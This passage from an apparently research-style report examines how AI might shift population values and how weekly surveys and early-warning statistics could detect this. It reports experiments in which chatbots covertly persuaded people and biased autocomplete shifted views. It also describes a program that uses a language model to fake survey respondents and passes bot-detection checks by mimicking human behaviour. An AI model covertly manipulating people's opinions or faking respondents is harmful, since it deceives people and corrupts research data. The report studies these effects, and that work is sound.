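The fit is good, but the standard errors are about 0.04, so other curves would fit too. A half-life of four weeks corresponds to a recovery rate of 0.17 per week and a weekly autocorrelation of 0.84. That is slower than the recovery of the *destabilised* population in the polling example, which had a rate of 0.22 and an autocorrelation of 0.8. Slow recovery may therefore be normal for some attitudes, and a high autocorrelation is cause for alarm only if it has risen.

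The effects faded at different rates. Agreement that too much social media harms young people's mental health was 0.18 SD lower at first and only 0.03 SD lower after nine weeks. Agreement that *scientists* consider social media harmful fell by a similar amount at first but was still about 0.1 SD lower after eight weeks. This may be because people often hear about the harms from friends and the news, but rarely hear anything that would correct their impression of what scientists think.

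The side experiment also randomised scattered individuals, so it cannot measure the recovery rate of a whole population, which early-warning signals depend on. Its participants drifted back to their old views while living among people whom nobody had tried to persuade. If an AI system influenced a whole country at once, people would have fewer friends and colleagues with unchanged views to pull them back, so recovery could be slower.

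### Moral judgements

People can change their minds about basic income without changing what they value. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied moral judgements, which are closer to values. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated how immoral eight acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then spent five minutes discussing each of four acts with a chatbot that tried to shift their rating without telling them. For the other four, they chatted about a neutral subject, such as cats and dogs. They rated each act again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

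The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. High ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and were 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who also gave low ratings, the low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Average ratings of the control acts did not change significantly.

Teng and colleagues report effects of roughly 0.7 to 2 SD, much larger than the 0.36 SD from the open conversation about basic income. Most of the gap arises because they divide by the spread among ratings that all lie on the same side of the midpoint, a restriction that makes the spread small. In their pilot survey, people's ratings of a single act had a standard deviation of 2.0 to 2.8 points. Divided by that standard deviation, the half-point fall is about 0.2 SD and the rise of 1.25 points is about 0.5 SD.

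The design also makes it hard to tell persuasion from regression to the mean. People's ratings vary somewhat from one time to the next, so someone whose first rating was unusually high tends to give a lower one next time, with or without a chatbot. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, this tendency looks like persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for it by separating control acts with high first ratings from those with low ones. Neither group's ratings changed significantly within the session, so the immediate effect is probably real.

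Over the following two weeks, however, ratings of the high-rated control acts fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between persuaded and control ratings also narrowed. Measuring how much persuasion remained would require comparing the whole change, from first rating to follow-up, between acts that started out equally high. For low ratings, the comparison of the last two surveys involved only about 20 people and was inconclusive.

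Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should be punished, but the overall effect on these ratings had disappeared after two weeks. The chatbot's influence did not spread far beyond the moral judgements it had targeted, but this does not show that those judgements were superficial, because the chatbot had not argued about punishment. An effect that lasts two weeks is also consistent with the social media experiment, in which more than half of the initial effect remained after three weeks and almost none after nine.

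Judging a particular act is different from ranking one value above another. Rahman and colleagues measured such rankings directly in the experiment described in the first section, but the shift they found had almost disappeared one task later. Neither experiment shows a lasting change in what people consider important.

### Biased writing assistants and history summaries

AI can also influence opinions without any discussion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it affected both what they wrote and the attitudes they later reported in a survey.

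In a March 2026 *Science Advances* study, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work to several political issues. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the study's two experiments included more than 2,500 people in total. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. Those who received them ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues had about the same effect, at 0.49 points.

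The result is more convincing because the second experiment recorded opinions weeks beforehand and the control group's opinions did not shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Attitudes moved even among people who used none of the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Similar suggestions had less influence when shown as static text, and warning people about the bias did not help, according to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. A population's attitudes could therefore shift without many people noticing why, but the study does not show how long the shift lasts.

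In all these experiments on attitudes and moral judgements, researchers told the AI system which side to take. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether AI text influences readers when nobody has asked for a slant. In the study, 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests calling for more attention to ethnic minorities in university teaching. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, but the researchers had requested a liberal or conservative slant in some of them. Straight afterwards, readers answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate.

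| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The unrequested slant had half the effect of the deliberate liberal slant. This kind of influence may matter more for value drift than arguments tailored to each person, because it pushes all readers in the same direction and so moves the average. But the evidence for it is weaker. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the ordinary summaries had no significant effect in any group. The comparison also measures only the effect of reading GPT-4o instead of Wikipedia, not how far either departs from a neutral account.

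### More uniform expression

Monitoring for lock-in also requires evidence on whether AI makes people more alike, and there is a fair amount of it for writing. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions and then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. On 22 of 29 measures, ratings varied less for the AI-assisted paragraphs than for the human ones. For example, ratings of how confident the writers seemed had a standard deviation of 20.5 points on a 100-point scale for the AI-assisted paragraphs, compared with 24.1 for the human ones.

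The same AI versions made writers' political opinions seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Writers said they disliked this kind of distortion, but they edited the AI text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a move towards neutrality instead. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people with no strong view may have relied on it more. A second test avoided this problem by having three AI models revise 86 student essays from 2021 in response to an expert's comments. The AI revisions were large and moved the essays in a common direction, whereas the students'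 own revisions had been small and had gone in different directions.

These studies measured text, not what the writers believed. An analyst who tracked opinion through online posts might see the spread of views shrink only because more people had started writing with AI. The falling diversity that Qiu and colleagues found in WildChat has a similar limitation. Uniform writing could still later affect its readers' attitudes. In a further experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted writing persuaded readers more when it distorted the writer's views more.

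Evidence about the AI models themselves is also only indirect evidence that AI changes attitudes. In their review *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) describe tests in which GPT-3.5, an older model, answered questionnaires about values with much less variation than people from different cultures. But models that give similar answers do not automatically make their users more alike, and some claims about uniformity are overstated. A 2025 paper on an "Artificial Hivemind" reported that metaphors about time from 25 language models formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) finds more than two clusters on every topic it examined and points out that the earlier paper had no human answers for comparison.

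Simulations can suggest how such effects might spread through groups. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models played all the people. Neutral AI advice had more influence in groups of similar people than in mixed groups. The paper presents its results as hypotheses for later studies.

### Years of ordinary use

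No study appears to have measured what years of ordinary AI use do to the values of a whole population. Sourati and colleagues note a similar lack of long-term studies on how people think and reason. Daniel Karell, senior author of the study on AI history summaries, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the summaries' effects are modest "but could compound" with frequent use. Whether they compound depends on how much of each small effect is permanent.

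Suppose the covert persuasion about basic income gave people an equal push every week, and half of each push faded every four weeks. The 0.034 SD measured after eight weeks would then be three quarters of the maximum, and the effect would level off at about 0.045 SD however long the persuasion continued. If instead a tenth of each push were permanent and only the rest faded, the total after five years would be about 0.2 SD, more than half the effect of the open conversation, and it would still be growing.

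Both calculations assume that the hundredth attempt at persuasion works as well as the first, which is doubtful. They also describe deliberate persuasion, whereas ordinary use may offer fewer opportunities to persuade. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 6% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues during one week in September 2026. However, an AI system might also influence values through advice about work, family or health that nobody would classify as political.

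The existing follow-ups are too short and too imprecise to distinguish temporary shifts in attitude from partly permanent ones. In the social media experiment, if a tenth of the shift were permanent, about 0.05 SD would have remained after nine weeks, compared with 0.036 SD if all of it were going to fade eventually. The measured shift was 0.027 SD with a standard error of 0.043, which is compatible with both.

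## Choosing survey data that could carry the signal

In the side experiment by Velez and colleagues, half of the chatbot's effect on attitudes faded in about four weeks. If a whole population recovers at a similar speed, monitoring it requires a survey every week or two. Each survey needs enough respondents to distinguish a real fluctuation of one percentage point from sampling error, and the method must stay the same for years. The best-known surveys of values were designed to track change over decades, so they are too infrequent.

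### How often the survey runs

A fluctuation that fades between two surveys leaves no trace in the second. In the polling example, the destabilised population had a weekly autocorrelation of 0.8, so four fifths of a deviation remained after a week, but only 0.8^52, or about 0.00001, would remain after a year. Even less would remain in the quiet population, whose weekly autocorrelation was 0.5, so a yearly survey would show an autocorrelation of about zero for both. Yearly surveys can reveal only very slow recovery. For example, a weekly autocorrelation of 0.98, at which half of a disturbance takes 34 weeks to fade, becomes 0.35 at a yearly interval.

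| Series | Usual interval in one country | Respondents per wave | Start | A weekly autocorrelation of 0.98 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 5 to 6 years | at least 1,200 | 1981 | less than 0.01 |
| General Social Survey (US) | 2 years | 3,309 in 2024 | 1972 | 0.12 |
| European Social Survey | 2 years | about 1,500 | 2002 | 0.12 |
| Gallup's questions on moral acceptability (US) | 1 year | about 1,000 | 2001 | 0.35 |
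| Understanding Society (UK household panel) | 1 year | tens of thousands | 2009 | 0.35 |
| Weekly tracker from the polling example | 1 week | 1,000 | – | 0.98 |

The World Values Survey (WVS) covers the most countries and asks the most relevant questions, but it is the least suitable for this purpose because it runs too rarely. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* describes a five-year cycle, and *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses US waves from 2006, 2011 and 2017. For 2026 and 2027, an agreement published by the European Values Study (EVS, 2023) recommends that the EVS and WVS split a national sample where feasible, with at least 1,200 people in each half. That improves each measurement, but even a country that has taken part since 1981 has only about eight measurements.

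The General Social Survey has 35 waves (Ghenis 2026, *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*), collected over 52 years. Suppose an analyst split them into two halves and found that the autocorrelation between waves rose from 0.5 in the first half to 0.8 in the second. Even if the waves had no sampling error, that rise would be only about 1.2 times its standard error.

Splitting a wave into weeks does not help either. NORC, which runs the survey, collected the 2024 data between April and December, at about 85 interviews a week. Samples of that size give a sampling variance of 29 squared percentage points, compared with a true variance of around 1.

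A yearly survey could in principle still show variance rising, because variance over time does not depend on the interval between surveys. But with 1,000 respondents a year, sampling error would make the true tripling look like a 1.6-fold increase. If an analyst compared the variance in one ten-year period with that in the next, an increase that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Without a usable autocorrelation, the analyst also could not tell whether variance rose because recovery slowed or because shocks grew stronger.

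Commercial pollsters run weekly trackers, but these mostly ask about politicians, parties and the economy. Anyone who wants weekly data on values will probably have to commission it.

Social media posts could substitute for surveys and arrive every second, but the values they express are hard to rate consistently. In *Whose Values?* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 1,079 people which values they saw expressed in 5,211 posts from X. People agreed little with each other, and a language model's ratings agreed with people even less. A model adjusted to each rater's own judgements did much better. A constant bias in the ratings would be tolerable for early-warning signals, because it would affect every week equally. A bigger problem is that the classifier, the platform's users and its recommendation algorithm would all have to stay the same for years.

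AI-simulated respondents could fill the gaps between survey waves, but their answers would not be evidence about people. Pi and colleagues trained language models to predict each demographic group's answers in the next wave from its earlier answers and major news events. Such forecasts may be useful for other purposes, but here the model would produce the fluctuations between waves and any autocorrelation in them. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) also found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

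### How many people it asks

For a yes-or-no question near 50%, the sampling variance in squared percentage points is 2,500 divided by the number of respondents, so with 1,000 people it is 2.5. Suppose that while the population is stable, the true average fluctuates with a variance of 1, a round number slightly above the 0.72 in the polling example. When the weekly autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the true variance rises to 3.1.

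If the pollster draws a new sample each week, the sampling errors are independent. They add to the variance but not to the link between neighbouring weeks, so

observed autocorrelation = true autocorrelation × true variance / (true variance + sampling variance).

With 1,000 respondents, this gives 0.5 × 1/3.5 = 0.14 before the loss of stability and 0.8 × 3.1/5.6 = 0.44 after it.

| Respondents per week | Sampling variance | Observed autocorrelation before | Observed autocorrelation after | Rise, in standard errors |
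|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 1.3 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| No sampling error | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The last column compares two periods of 50 weeks and uses Bartlett's formula for the standard error of an autocorrelation. A common shortcut, √((1 − a²)/50) for each period with observed autocorrelation a, is too optimistic here because it is meant for a series without sampling error. It gives 1.6 standard errors for 1,000 respondents and 2.1 for 4,000. The rise in variance is about as hard to detect as the rise in autocorrelation.

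Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance. Even perfect measurement barely reaches that threshold, because 50 weeks contain few independent fluctuations. Beyond about 4,000 respondents, extra weeks help much more than extra people. With 1,000 respondents and two periods of 200 weeks, the rise would be 2.7 standard errors. But collecting that data would take nearly eight years, and in the earlier example of a weakening norm, the same loss of stability took two years.

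Cost is a serious obstacle too. Interviewing 4,000 people a week for 100 weeks takes 400,000 interviews, while the General Social Survey has included just over 75,000 people since 1972. Spreading the same interviews over more dates would not solve this. With seven daily polls of 143 people instead of a weekly poll of 1,000, the observed day-to-day autocorrelation would rise from 0.05 to 0.15, an increase of only about one standard error.

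Asking better questions is a cheaper way to improve the data. If opinions follow a bell curve, a yes-or-no question that splits the curve in the middle loses over a third of the information about the average, so it needs about 1,570 respondents to be as precise as a finely graded scale with 1,000. Averaging answers to several questions about the same value reduces the error further.

The sample size also has to stay constant, or the analyst has to correct for changes in it. If a pollster doubles the sample from 1,000 to 2,000, the observed autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.22 and the observed variance falls from 3.5 to 2.25, even though opinion behaves as before. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance removes this distortion. But the analyst can't calculate the sampling variance from the number of interviews alone, because weighting makes some interviews count more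 than others. In *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* (2026), Wells, Sparkman and Bautista report that extra interviews with ethnic minorities substantially increased the number of respondents in those groups but only modestly increased the effective sample size, which measures how much information the interviews contain.

Analysts also need the raw weekly figures, not the rolling averages that some trackers publish. Neighbouring three-week averages share two of their three samples, so their autocorrelation would be 0.67 even if opinion never moved.

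### The same people or new ones

Interviewing the same people every week removes much of the sampling error. It also lets the analyst measure how much each person's answers vary around their own usual level, a third kind of variation to keep separate from variance over time and spread across people.

Suppose each answer on a scale from 0 to 100 is the sum of three independent parts: the person's usual position, a temporary personal fluctuation, and a shift that everyone shares that week. Suppose also that an AI assistant draws people's usual positions closer together while the population is losing stability. The figures in this table are illustrative variances.

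| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in usual position | 400 | 225 |
| Each person's own passing fluctuations | 100 | 100 |
| Shared weekly shifts | 1 | 3 |
| **Spread across people** (first two rows) | 500 | 325 |
| **Fluctuation within a person** (second and third rows) | 101 | 103 |
| **Variance over time** (third row) | 1 | 3 |

Variance over time has tripled, which is a warning sign. But an analyst who pools all of a year's answers and calculates their variance would get 501 before and 328 after, and conclude that opinion has become more stable. If people had moved further apart instead, pooling could cause a false alarm.

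Within a person, both the amount of fluctuation and its autocorrelation barely change. If the weekly autocorrelation of people's own fluctuations is 0.3, and that of the shifts they share rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a typical person's overall autocorrelation rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. Psychologists who look for early-warning signals in a patient are right to use that patient's own series, because the patient is the system that may tip. For a population, the analyst has to average across people before computing the statistics.

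Growing similarity also affects the signals indirectly, by reducing sampling error. Suppose the variance across people falls by a quarter, so the sampling variance of a weekly poll falls from 2.5 to about 1.9. The observed variance then falls from 3.5 to 2.9 and the observed autocorrelation rises from 0.14 to 0.17, even though the population recovers as fast as before.

The table also shows why a panel is more precise. When the same people answer each week, their usual positions affect every weekly average equally, so only their temporary fluctuations add sampling error to the weekly changes. Here these fluctuations make up a fifth of the spread, so a panel of 1,000 tracks weekly movement as precisely as new samples of 5,000. The gain would be smaller if lasting differences between people made up less of the spread. Temporary fluctuations may also last longer than a week, which would make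 the remaining sampling error somewhat autocorrelated.

Existing panels survey values far too infrequently to exploit this. The panel in the Dutch branch of the *World Values Survey*, for example, covers 2012, 2020 and 2026. Such long intervals work for measuring lasting change.

One problem with a weekly panel is panel conditioning, where taking part changes people's answers. Someone who rates the importance of tradition every Monday may begin to think about it more, or may remember last week's answer and repeat it. Repeated answers reduce short-term fluctuations, so observed variance falls and observed autocorrelation rises.

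Dropout can change a panel's results even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of a panel agrees with a statement at the start, and each week 1% of those who agree leave, compared with 0.8% of those who disagree. After 50 weeks, agreement will have fallen by 2.5 percentage points. The panel will also have lost over a third of its members, which increases the sampling error. Weighting can correct for the loss of young or less educated members, but not for people with a particular view leaving faster than others of the same age and education.

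Adding new members solves some of this if the rate of replacement stays constant. Suppose a pollster who used to draw 1,000 new people each week starts keeping half of them for the following week. If four fifths of the spread across people persists from week to week, the sampling errors of consecutive weeks will have a correlation of 0.4. The observed autocorrelation of a stable population then rises from 0.14 to 0.43, almost exactly the figure that indicates lost stability when every sample is new. The variance doesn't change, so an analyst who requires both signals to rise would avoid this false alarm.

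### Changes of survey mode and wording

That safeguard does not work when the way people take the survey changes. People often respond differently to an interviewer than to a web page, especially on sensitive subjects. If a weekly poll of 1,000 people moves online halfway through a 50-week period, and this alone raises agreement by three points, the observed variance for the period becomes 5.75 and the autocorrelation 0.45. These are close to the 5.6 and 0.44 that a real loss of stability would have produced.

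The General Social Survey shows how hard it is to avoid such breaks. It relied mainly on face-to-face interviews until the pandemic, switched to the web and telephone in 2021, and has combined all three since 2022. In *What's New in 2024*, NORC recommends that anyone publishing results from 2021, 2022 or 2024 include a warning that changes from earlier trends may reflect real change, the new methods, or both.

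The warning applies to an apparent reversal in attitudes to homosexuality. The share of Americans who said in the survey that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" rose from 57% in 2018 to 62% in 2021, as Ghenis reports, and then fell to 55% in 2024. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* examines 143 attitude questions from 2022 and 2024. On 70% of them, answers given face to face or by telephone were closer to the 2016–2018 results than online answers were. Adjusting for demographic differences did not remove the pattern. Moving the survey online and then partly back could therefore explain part of the rise in 2021 and the later fall. The size of this effect is uncertain because, as NORC cautions, a simple comparison of web and face-to-face answers also reflects differences between the people who use each mode.

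Other evidence suggests that at least some of the fall was real. Gallup (2026) asks in its own yearly survey whether same-sex relations are morally acceptable. The share who said yes dropped from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and has stayed near that level since. Gallup attributes most of the recent decline in support on LGBTQ+ issues to Republicans, which fits a political cause better than a change in interviewing. The whole seven-point drop happened between two consecutive yearly surveys, so the series has no observations from the months just before or during it.

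Question wording can also change. The General Social Survey has used two versions of its question on same-sex marriage, and Rosenfeld points out that the pandemic-era switch in survey mode could also have caused a difference between 2018 and 2021.

Survey changes that are harmless for most purposes can matter for early-warning signals. In 2024, NORC added 677 people from its online panel to the survey's main sample. Wells and colleagues compared national estimates with and without these people and found that 91% of the estimates differed by no more than one percentage point. That is reassuring for someone who wants to know what Americans think, but one point is the size of a typical fluctuation in the weekly example.

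If a pollster has to change mode, it can run the old and new modes together for a while and assign people to them at random. NORC did something similar in 2022 and 2024, when it randomised whether it first offered people the web or a face-to-face interview. The European Social Survey has also run experiments in which it invited people by post to answer online, and *Responding as Expected?* (2026) uses them to study sensitive attitudes. The overlap has to last long enough to measure the difference between modes precisely. With 1,000 people a week in each mode, the standard error of that difference is 2.2 points after one week and 0.7 after ten.

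### Answers written by AI

AI can also distort survey results by answering the surveys. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built a program that completes online surveys on its own. It uses a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to generate the answers of an invented person of a given age, education and party, and keeps a record of its earlier answers. The program imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions designed to catch bots and careless people. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls taken just before the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

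Weekly polls on values would be vulnerable too. Adding 64 fake respondents who all agreed with a statement to an evenly divided sample of 1,000 would raise agreement by three points. Doing this every week from mid-year onwards would affect the signals about as much as the change of survey mode.

In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues question whether this happens in practice. They argue that completing a survey from a link is much easier than lasting for months on a platform that checks identities, devices and past behaviour. *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of its five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise the company.

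Estimates of how common AI answers are vary enormously:

- Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, linked workers' donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 survey submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of them, with no detectable increase over more than three years.
- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for automated answering. It flagged 11–16% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform.
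- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of respondents failed its AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.
- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes evidently AI-written answers in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies.

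These figures partly measure different things, since a person who asks ChatGPT for help with one answer is not an automated respondent. Guntuku's evidence is the most direct, because it records actual use instead of inferring it from the answers. But people who automate entire surveys are unlikely to donate their chat histories, and the study did not cover other chatbots. The low figures for automated respondents come from a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's own detector. The detector classified all 249 test cases correctly, but Westwood objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders cannot check it. The estimates of 6% to 41% may be too high, because careless people online probably fail such tests more often than people who take them with a researcher in the room.

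A stable share of AI answers would do limited harm to early-warning signals. If a tenth of all answers came from AI and those answers never changed, the measured variance of the real fluctuations would shrink by 19%. A growing share would create a trend, which the analyst could remove.

Updates to the AI models are a bigger problem. Suppose AI writes a tenth of the answers, and a new model version agrees with a statement 70% of the time, up from 40% for the old version. The poll would jump by three points on the release date without any human changing their mind, which would undermine comparisons of opinion before and after each release. If AI wrote 1% of the answers, the jump would be only 0.3 points and hard to notice.

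AI-written survey answers, like AI-written online posts, could be mistaken for lock-in. A researcher quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business warns that participants who use AI to answer open-ended questions may make the responses more alike.

Screening out suspicious respondents is only a partial solution. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), Mercer tested three methods on 11,114 people who had signed up for online surveys: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching names to voter records. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but no method was reliable, and matching to voter records increased error because it removed genuine people. Changing the screening method partway through monitoring would create another break in the series.

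Recruiting people by address offers better protection. The Pew Research Center draws its panel at random from a list of US home addresses and invites people by post, so nobody can sign up with a false identity. Westwood also thinks address-based samples are likely to be immune to fake respondents. But real panel members can still ask a chatbot how to answer. To check for this, a pollster could interview a smaller group face to face throughout. A real shift in opinion should appear in both groups, while one caused by AI-written answers should appear only online. At 200 face-to-face interviews a week, the pollster would need about ten weeks of interviews before a three-point jump and ten weeks after it to measure the jump at 1.9 standard errors.

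## Computing the indicators and testing for a rise

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people the same question every week for 200 weeks, with the same wording and survey mode. An analyst wants to use the 200 weekly averages to test whether opinion is losing stability. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the usual procedure. The analyst removes the slow trend, computes autocorrelation and variance in a window that slides along the series, measures whether they rise, and compares the rise with what chance would produce. The paper demonstrates this on simulated vegetation that collapses when grazing becomes too heavy. The simulated series had 970 observations before the collapse, which would take almost 19 years to collect at one a week. With only 200, a poor choice at any step can hide a real rise or create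 a false one.

### Choosing the questions

The signals appear only in variables that move in the direction in which the system is losing stability. If a population is about to drop the norm that humans should make medical decisions, its answers about income tax will fluctuate as usual. Many questions are only partly related to the norm. Answers about trust in doctors, for example, might depend on both the weakening norm and unrelated news about hospitals.

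*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* works out what happens in such mixed cases. Let U be the part of the movement that comes from the weakening norm, and S the stable rest. If the two are independent, then

variance of the answers = variance of U + variance of S,

and the autocorrelation of the answers is the average of the two autocorrelations, weighted by these variances. Take the norm from the previous section, whose variance rises from 1 to 3.1 while its autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If stable movements add a variance of 6 with an autocorrelation of 0.5, the total variance rises by only 30%, from 7 to 9.1, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Sampling error then makes even these increases harder to see.

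Both signals eventually become clear, because the unstable part grows without limit, but they may come too late. In the paper's model, the variance of U is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point. If the question measured only the norm, an analyst who raises the alarm when variance is 50% above its starting level would have 44% of the original distance left. If stable movements contribute six times as much variance as U at the start, only 5% is left. An analyst who mistakes a mixed question for one that measures only the norm will also overestimate the distance to the tipping point.

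The safest option is to write several questions about the specific norm that AI seems to be putting under pressure, and average the answers. This requires a theory of what might tip. Without one, the analyst can ask about many topics and look for the combination of answers that fluctuates most. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) shows that near many tipping points, fluctuations concentrate in a single combination of variables. But further from a tipping point, the combination that fluctuates most may just reflect which topics get the most news coverage.

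A bad choice of question is hard to notice because its indicators stay flat, as they would in a stable population. Testing every available question makes a false alarm likely. With 20 independent questions and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The analyst should therefore choose the questions before running any tests.

### Removing the slow trend

Autocorrelation only makes sense if the observations are evenly spaced. When the pollster has missed a week, filling the gap with the average of its neighbours makes the series smoother and raises autocorrelation. If gaps become more common over time, autocorrelation rises in a way that looks like a warning. Leaving the gaps open and using only pairs of adjacent weeks avoids this. The series also has to end before any shift that has already happened, since a window that contains the shift will show a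 very large variance.

The analyst next removes the trend because, as an earlier section showed, it can imitate both signals. Dakos and colleagues used Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each observation with an average of its neighbours, weighted towards the nearest weeks. The analyst then subtracts this smooth curve from the data. The main choice is the bandwidth, which sets how many neighbours count. Dakos and colleagues set it to 10% of the series length, or 20 weeks in this example. A simpler alternative, which needs no bandwidth, is to analyse the change from each week to the next (first differences).

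The table shows how each method affects the signal of a real loss of stability when there is no trend to remove and no sampling error. The bandwidth here is the standard deviation of the bell curve that sets the weights.

| Method | Variance over time, before and after | Lag-1 autocorrelation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No detrending | 1 → 3.1 | 0.5 → 0.8 |
| Gaussian smoothing, 20 weeks | 0.92 → 2.4 | 0.46 → 0.74 |
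| Gaussian smoothing, 2 weeks | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0 → 0.13 |
| First differences | 1 → 1.24 | −0.25 → −0.10 |

The 20-week bandwidth preserves most of the signal. The two-week bandwidth follows the data so closely that it removes the slow fluctuations along with the trend, and first differences have a similar effect. In an example from Dakos and colleagues, very narrow bandwidths turned the rise in variance into a fall. An autocorrelation near or below zero after detrending can be a sign that the bandwidth is too narrow, although heavy sampling error also lowers it. If the bandwidth is too wide, part of the trend remains, and the detrended series stays above or below zero for months at a time.

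In real-time monitoring, the smooth curve is least reliable for the most recent weeks, the weeks that matter most to the analyst, because there are no later observations to include in the average. Each new survey can change the trend estimated for the past few months, which also changes the indicators.

### Sliding a window along the series

The analyst computes both indicators for weeks 1 to 100, then for weeks 2 to 101, and so on. In each window, the variance is the average squared deviation from the window's mean. For the autocorrelation, the analyst multiplies each week's deviation by the next week's, averages these products, and divides by the variance.

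With survey data, it is better to subtract the sampling variance from the observed variance before dividing. For the stable population in the previous section, this corrects the observed autocorrelation of 0.14 to the true 0.5. The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of sampling error. A more elaborate option in Dakos and colleagues is a time-varying autoregressive model, which estimates measurement error and the changing autocorrelation together and needs no windows.

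Dakos and colleagues used windows half as long as the series. Longer windows give less noisy estimates but respond later to change, because they mix old and new conditions. With 1,000 respondents a week, the uncorrected autocorrelation in a 50-week window has a standard error of about 0.15, slightly more than its expected value in a stable population. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* used 30-day windows on data collected every three days, so each window held only ten observations, and the indicators often fell when theory predicted a rise.

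### Measuring the rise with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau measures how consistently an indicator rises across successive windows. It is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If four windows have autocorrelations of 0.40, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for an unbroken fall to 1 for an unbroken rise. In the grazing example, tau for autocorrelation was 0.94.

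That number is less impressive than it looks, because overlapping windows inflate tau. A 100-week window fits into the 200-week series at 101 positions, and each step replaces only one of the 100 weeks. Even in a stable population, the variance therefore follows a random walk. It moves up or down by chance and most of each change persists, which often looks like a trend. If the 101 values were independent, chance alone would give tau a standard deviation of about 0.07. For a long random walk, the standard deviation is about 0.49, so a tau of 0.5 is quite ordinary in a stable population.

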